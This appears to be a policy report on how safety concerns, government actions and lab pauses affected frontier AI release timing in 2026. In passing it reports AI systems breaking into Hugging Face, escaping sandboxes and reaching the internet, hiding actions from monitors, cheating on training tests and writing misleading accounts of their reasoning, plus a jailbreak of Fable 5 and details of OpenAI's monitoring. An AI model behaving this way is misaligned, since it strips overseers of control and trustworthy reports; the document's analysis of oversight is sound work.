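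The loss was probably real but smaller than that suggests. Graham told Axios in April that Anthropic had never formally planned to put this version on general sale. Chips were also so scarce in June that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had the capacity to keep it there longer, so the company could not have sold an even more expensive model to everyone in April. Fable 5 still took first place on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, so Anthropic had kept at least part of its lead.

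Scarce chips and commercial secrecy cannot explain everything, though. Neither gives Anthropic a reason to keep blocking hacking requests after putting the model on sale, at the risk of annoying paying customers. The hacking results also have some outside support, so although Anthropic may well have benefited from the publicity, it did not invent the danger. The British AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 could complete a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them.

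### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic and OpenAI's staged releases in 2026 all depended on running the model on computers they control. They run classifiers on each request, can withdraw a user's access, and can tighten a filter overnight when someone finds a way around it. A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives up these controls. Anyone can run a copy without a classifier, retrain it to stop refusing, and keep it after the developer changes its mind.

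A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still stage the release beforehand. It can publish smaller sizes first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or give security teams the weights under contract some weeks before everyone else. But publishing the full weights happens all at once and can't be undone. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a closed lab can therefore give defenders a head start of roughly four months at most. GLM-5.3 illustrates the problem because anyone could download earlier models in its line.

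## Government review and legal duties before release

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, and persuaded OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before everyone else. Neither action was based on a law written for AI models.

Reports on such cases often say that a government "approved" or "blocked" a model, which can mean four quite different things.

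| Arrangement | What the developer does | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Makes a document public, such as a summary of its safety tests | The launch waits until the document is ready |
| Duty to notify | Tells an authority about a model or an accident | Usually none |
| Voluntary testing | Lets a government body test the model first | As much delay as the developer accepts |
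| Power to stop a release | Obeys an order to withhold or withdraw the model | Lasts until the authority relents |

Voluntary testing is hard to separate in practice from a government power to stop releases, because a company that expects the government to use such a power has a strong reason to volunteer.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

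Export controls usually restrict sending goods or technical data abroad, but US rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2022. The Fable directive seems to have worked the same way, since The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department later dropped a "licence requirement". Anthropic said the government had cited national security authorities, but did not name a statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls against AI models.

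The letter did not explain the concern either, so Anthropic at first had to rely on what officials told it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the demonstration. It warned that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no lab could release a new model. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

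If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension took away no capability that attackers couldn't get from other models. The government still had some reason to worry, because only safeguards kept Fable's users from Mythos's hacking ability, and within three days officials had a report of a way past some of them. But a ban based on nationality was poorly suited to that danger, since an American attacker could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality.

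Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

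The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, almost a quarter of the 84 days before Fable 5.1 replaced it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the gap to two weeks, and The Next Web rounds it to roughly three.

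Anthropic's promises may affect release dates for longer than the suspension did. It has promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test both. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. The scale has no legal force, so the government could still order a recall over a jailbreak with a low score.

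### The GPT-5.6 preview

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the model to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

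No legal basis is known for the request. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that told agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme by 1 August, so there was no scheme to apply in late June. OpenAI still had good reason to agree, because Fable 5 was off the market at the time. But fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic received its directive.

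The preview began on 26 June. Accounts differ on whether the government could decide who took part or was only notified. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) described case-by-case approval.

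OpenAI objected more mildly than Anthropic had. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including cybersecurity defenders. It accepted the preview as the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither Axios nor OpenAI mentions any change to the model or its safeguards in return for the wider release, whereas Anthropic had to build a new classifier. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

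Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law, since the June order rules out mandatory licensing, but OpenAI had still held back a general launch at the government's request. The request probably delayed the launch by 13 days at most. OpenAI also said it was releasing in phases because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model.

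### The White House's voluntary schemes

The June order is meant to make such negotiations routine. *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the order assigns the work to the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments, acting through bodies that include the National Security Agency. Developers can also choose the partners who get early access together with the government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order therefore allows arrangements like the GPT-5.6 preview.

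Under the scheme, a developer would voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* places this period before the public release, but A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) places it before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. On the second reading, a lab that used the full 30 days and then ran a 63-day restricted preview, the length of Mythos Preview's, would reach general availability 93 days after giving the government access.

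The administration said in early August that the scheme was final, but it has not published the text. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the scheme contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a test of hacking ability. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by early November officials had refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them. Customers therefore can't tell which models the scheme covers or whether a particular launch went through it.

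CAISI, the body with the most experience of this testing, is also weak. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May, when it signed new or revised agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

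The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a separate one-page pledge about how companies govern themselves. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI committed to internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. According to the text, quoted at length in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

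Companies that signed the AI accord agreed on 3 December to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines are not tied to model releases. The quoted terms do not require a lab to show a model to the government before launch, and a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

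Sanger (2026) noted in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the Accord closely resembles the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, said the Biden administration recognised even then that pledges alone would not be enough.

### Binding rules and when they apply

The binding rules written for frontier models come from American states and the European Union.

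| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Moment it applies | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Launch day, and after serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Much as in California | No |
| Illinois's audit law | Audits start in 2028 | Once a year | No |
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce the model rules since August 2026 | During training, at launch and after serious incidents | Yes |
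| EU code of practice | Voluntary; signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act | Before launch | No |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. By the day a developer makes such a model available to outsiders, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and publish and follow a general safety framework. A lab that already publishes a system card at launch has little extra to do, so the law probably delays its releases very little. Its main effect is to bar labs from publishing the report weeks after launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The state can fine violators up to $1 million but cannot block a model.

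The law also covers releases to a limited group, because it exempts outside use only if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A lab that sells a preview to selected companies would therefore normally need a report on the first day of the preview rather than at general availability.

SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will give them 72 hours to report an incident. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws count cases in which a model uses deception to escape its developer's controls as incidents. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*. None of these states requires approval before release.

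The EU's first deadline comes much earlier and can fall months before launch. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a safety report by launch, or an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later.

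Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it does not approve launches in advance. The Act is the only law in the table with a power like the one the US government used against Fable 5, and it sets out a procedure for using that power. It applies once a developer puts the model on the EU market, so a lab that isn't ready can launch elsewhere first and in the EU later.

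### Minor versions, smaller tiers and internal models

California requires a new report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but does not define "substantially". Gemini 3.7 Flash would probably need one because of its large gain in coding, if Google used enough computing to train it. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users is a harder case, because it changed the model's manner more than its abilities.

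The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. If GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share a base model, they would count as one model in Europe and possibly as three in California. In Europe, the developer must still update its risk assessment to cover later versions, but a point release does not restart the process.

Both laws determine which models they cover by the amount of computing used in training, so smaller tiers may be exempt. A model below the threshold can still be as risky as GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI rated High. Distillation adds to the problem because the computing used to train the teacher model does not clearly count towards the student's total. The EU's rule is slightly stricter because it counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Labs seldom publish these totals, so outsiders usually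 can't check which tiers the laws cover.

Governments pay the least attention to models that labs use internally. California requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such models. Anthropic's summaries should therefore cover its Model 2, though the public may never see them. The EU generally exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to the company's products and do not affect people's rights. The White House scheme covers models being prepared for release.

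This gap mattered in July, when an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test that involved an unreleased model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill therefore probably would not have covered the July breach.

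The bill also fits poorly with frequent releases. It would cover only operators that earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year. If this test applies to each model separately, a new model could not meet it on launch day, and its developer might replace the model before it did.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Three larger proposals would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The proposals would affect release dates differently.

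Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would not require permission for every launch, so most release dates would not change. A statute would govern disputes like the one over Fable 5. The original bill would have barred states from adding certain new duties. Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep stronger state laws, but by late November she had not published the text of a revised bill.

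Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would affect release timing most, because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. If every launch by the three largest labs needed approval and each review took 30 days, the regulator would be reviewing two or three models at any time at the 2026 launch rate. A well-staffed agency could manage that, but CAISI at its present size probably could not. Exempting small tiers and point releases would remove most of the workload, so the bill's definition of an advanced model would matter a great deal.

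The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause unintentionally. Liability would give labs a reason to test for longer but would not set a testing period. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, which could hold back a strong model even if it passed every test.

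Some in the industry also want binding rules. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent tests, and suggested a waiting period before labs use a new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Anthropic would release about 21 models in that time at its 2026 pace.

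## Pauses, and models kept for internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic also held models back in 2026 without a government order or request. News reports called most of these decisions pauses, but the companies stopped different things and reduced different risks.

| Decision | Risks it reduces | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | A model breaking out of its test environment; a stronger model arriving before its safeguards are ready | Misuse and accidents involving models that already exist |
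| Limit on internal use | Unauthorised actions inside the company; AI speeding up research faster than people can check it | Theft of the weights; misuse by customers, if the model is also on sale |
| Delayed release | Misuse by customers, until the release | Theft, and anything the model does inside the company |
| Decision never to release | Misuse by customers, for good | The same as for a delay, with less outside scrutiny |

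Delaying a release can't prevent accidents during training and testing. A model runs code and uses other programs at those stages, so it can do damage before it is finished, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI slowed several kinds of work after the break-in, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of job before letting it resume.

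OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. When OpenAI published the post, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many jobs involving GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached its Critical level for hacking, had not resumed either. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that the pause was only partial. OpenAI mentioned no halt to pretraining, and its products stayed on sale.

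OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Small detectors now read the model's internal signals at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should stop the run. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first warning sign even if both time limits were met. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

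It is unclear how voluntary this pause was. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the Preparedness Framework already committed OpenAI to a pause at the Critical level. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the break-in had made them more urgent. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it would end.

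*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. On 14 September he wrote that "pacing" development did not mean stopping it, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He added that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. In his view, older safety policies had dealt mainly with the release of finished models.

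About six days later, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI contained the incident, and this time it also stopped running its frontier models internally. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days.

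During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

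The August work had evidently left gaps. The September findings are a good reason to stop training during such repairs, because a model in training might find the same gaps as the testers. But both times, OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. An OpenAI spokesperson said this was not the company's first such pause and probably not its last, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI приостановила обучение передовых моделей ИИ* (2026).

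OpenAI kept releasing models during the September pause. The pause began around 20 September, counting back 11 days from 1 October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, presumably because it had already finished training them.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's main disclosures came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what the company had done voluntarily and what he wanted Congress to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports four measures:

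- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones.

Anthropic delayed pretraining to protect its model weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

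This pause differed from OpenAI's. During pretraining a model only learns to predict text, so there is less immediate danger of it breaking into other systems. The pause helps later, if Anthropic has better security by the time the stronger model exists. Customers will also feel the delay later, because pretraining is only the first stage. A six-week slip from November would affect products some way into 2027 if Anthropic does not make up the time.

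Anthropic's hold on general releases affects customers more directly. According to Tech Trenches, the hold covers some newer models and lasts until the company's classifiers for detecting misuse improve. By 5 December, 26 days had passed since Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which is about its average gap between models in 2026, so the release dates do not yet show whether the hold has delayed anything.

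Anthropic delayed a release over safety before it had any product on sale. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure whether the new technology was safe.

Many delays have nothing to do with safety. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had put off Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Google had still not released its promised Gemini 3.5 Pro in early December 2026. A missed date alone doesn't show whether a model was too dangerous, too weak or too expensive to run, so outsiders depend on the company's explanation. Companies have a reason to cite safety, because it sounds better to customers than admitting that a model isn't good enough.

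### Models that stay inside the company

Labs deploy some models only internally, for use by their own staff and systems. They still benefit from these models, which can write code, run experiments and produce training data for other models.

Anthropic's Model 2 is the best-documented example. Anthropic's staff used it heavily, but the company did not plan to release it. In its August risk report, Anthropic said the model showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, according to Axios, though the gain was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to the Mythos class. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to sell.

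That explanation is plausible. A lab that tries several ways of training a model will end up with some versions it doesn't want to support as products. Anthropic did not say that Model 2 was too dangerous to release, so the choice not to release it shouldn't count as a safety decision without further evidence. However, Model 2 was harder to assess than earlier models, and Anthropic was less confident in its judgement because its most concrete tests of task performance no longer registered improvements.

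A model can also affect the public without being released. If Anthropic trains later products on data that Model 2 generated, those products could pick up some of Model 2's faults. Mistakes in the code Model 2 writes for Anthropic's systems could weaken the company's security.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some believed researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

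The sources gave two technical reasons for their fears. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them, sometimes by getting around safeguards. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it, which made them harder to monitor.

Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss, but they don't show what most employees at either company think. Outsiders can't test the claims about the unreleased models, but published results on released models are consistent with them. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and both are on public sale. There is good evidence that the labs have stronger models internally. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased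 OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Some insiders told Mills that the labs should keep their strongest models to themselves and give outsiders access only through products for office work, science and other fields. This would stop customers from using the models for hacking or weapons, as long as nobody stole the weights. It would not protect against a model that deceives its developers. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

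Keeping a much stronger model for internal use would also concentrate power. Altman had warned in September against letting one person or company use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. A lab with a much stronger private model would be better able to do that, and its competitors and the public might not know how far ahead it was. An AI analyst quoted by Axios in August worried that if other labs slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

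### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date in its announcement, or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic sets the plan, reports the delay and decides when to end it. Meanwhile, it released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. A Washington Post report, cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

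In its S-1 prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model by "more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The disclosure is the best evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did delay something.

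The timing supports this too. Anthropic disclosed the decision before November, when it had planned to start, so it can't have relabelled a start date it had already missed. It could still have expected to miss the date for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. The S-1 passage makes it likely that the delay was real but doesn't establish what would have happened without the delay.

The objection that products shipped on schedule is weaker. Anthropic must have pretrained the models it released in September and November before then, so delaying the next pretraining run could not have held them up. The releases do show that a lab can announce a pause without losing any sales in the short term. OpenAI's releases during its September pause fit the same pattern, although its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause came "at a real competitive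 cost".

How far a delay sets a lab back depends on how close its competitors are. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is nearly half of the roughly three months that Mythos's lead over OpenAI in turning software flaws into working attacks seems to have lasted. But Anthropic could recover part of the lost time if it uses the delay to improve its training methods.

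Embedded evaluators could settle some of these questions. METR's staff at Anthropic have access to many internal systems and could, in principle, compare the company's plans with its records of chip use. A lab could make this easier by telling evaluators in advance when each large run is due to start. thezvi praised both Anthropic and OpenAI for committing to embedded evaluators but thought neither was granting the full employee-like access it had promised, because the labs have intellectual property to protect.

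In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported in October.

Anthropic's 14-day rule is even harder to check than the start of a training run, because it depends on the purpose of the work. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt, but much research has both exempt and non-exempt purposes. For example, a better method for catching a model that cheats in training makes the model safer and probably better at its tasks. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say whether anyone will check or publish which jobs used the new model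 during the 14 days.

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei wants Congress to make the waiting period law and set it at 60 to 90 days. It is part of an outline that also includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a power to pace frontier development. The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. Amodei says models can't yet do this without people but may be able to soon.

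A rough calculation shows how much such a rule would slow a lab. Suppose the newest model makes research *s* times as fast as the previous one, and the lab may not use it for the first *w* days. The lab does *w* days of work with the older model that would have taken *w/s* days with the newer one, so its next model comes later by:

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

The table assumes that the next model would take 70 days without the rule, close to the latest gap between Fable models.

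| Speed-up from the newest model | Delay with a 14-day wait | Delay with a 60-day wait | Delay with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 14 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

In the top right-hand case, the lab finishes the next model with the old tools in 84 days, before the wait ends, so the formula does not apply and the delay is 14 days.

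The rule delays a lab only slightly while each new model helps research a little, and delays it more when the help becomes large, which is when self-improvement could get out of control. It also prevents an improvement from speeding up further research until the wait is over. The calculation assumes that research speed limits progress. If chips are the limit instead, the delays would be smaller. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would cause little delay at present unless its newest model helps far more than the one before, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

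Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objected that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong, or say whether he would support a pause that every country joined.

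The outline has no bill text or sponsor. Tech Trenches also contrasts it with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported in October. That draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law. An Anthropic policy lead had already said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

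On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei's waiting period would limit how soon a lab may use it. OpenAI's first principle was that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Its second was that labs should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold of ability.

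OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick alongside other tests. To go beyond the first threshold, a lab would have to show that people could still monitor its models. That condition is sensible given OpenAI's own results with Astra, and it would be hard to meet if the models Mills's sources described really do hide their reasoning. But OpenAI did not specify a number for the first threshold, a timetable or a body to enforce the limits.

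AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of ability is developed in a given country or internationally. OpenAI's plan fits that definition once someone specifies the level. Amodei's waiting period would work without an agreed measure of intelligence, but regulators would need to know what each lab does every day with its unreleased models and decide which new models count as frontier models.

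Both companies want rivals to accept the same constraints. OpenAI said that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Competitors that agree to slow down together may also face problems under antitrust law, which restricts agreements that limit competition. Altman wrote in September that labs could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption or new legislation, but the work he described consisted of measures each company could take alone, such as writing safety cases and admitting independent auditors.

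## What release dates reveal about progress inside the labs

Outsiders see when a lab releases a model, but rarely when the lab finished it. Two releases close together may mean that the lab finished two models in quick succession, or that it held the earlier one back longer than the later one.

A model's release lag is the time from its first use inside the lab to its general availability. For any two models from one lab:

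time between releases = time between first internal uses + (lag of the later model − lag of the earlier one)

Suppose a lab's staff start using a model on 1 January and the lab puts it on general sale 105 days later, on 16 April. Staff start using the next model on 1 May, and it goes on sale 30 days later, on 31 May. Staff got the models 120 days apart, but customers got them 120 + (30 − 105) = 45 days apart, although the lab's research has not sped up. If the first lag were 30 days and the second 105, models that staff got 45 days apart would reach customers 120 days apart, and the lab would seem to have slowed down.

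Fable 5 went on sale 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used its forerunner, Mythos Preview, so a lag of that length between internal use and release is realistic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats first internal use and release as separate events, and marks both for Mythos Preview on its chart of code written per employee.

A changing lag badly distorts a single gap between releases but only slightly distorts the average over a long series, because only the lags of the first and last models affect that average. Anthropic's seven gaps between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5 total 488 days, an average of 70. If the lag had fallen by 75 days over that period, the models would have arrived inside the company 80 days apart on average. The lag also can't fall below zero, so a lab can speed up its launches by shortening it only for a while.

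### Whether faster releases mean faster progress

Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (February 2026) noted that OpenAI had followed its December Codex model with a much stronger one in under two months, when gaps of six months or a year had been common. The post predicted four major updates within a year and said the fourth might come only a month after the third, because the models would be helping to update themselves.

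OpenAI released five top models in the following ten months, at intervals of 49 to 77 days. The intervals did not shrink, contrary to the post's prediction.

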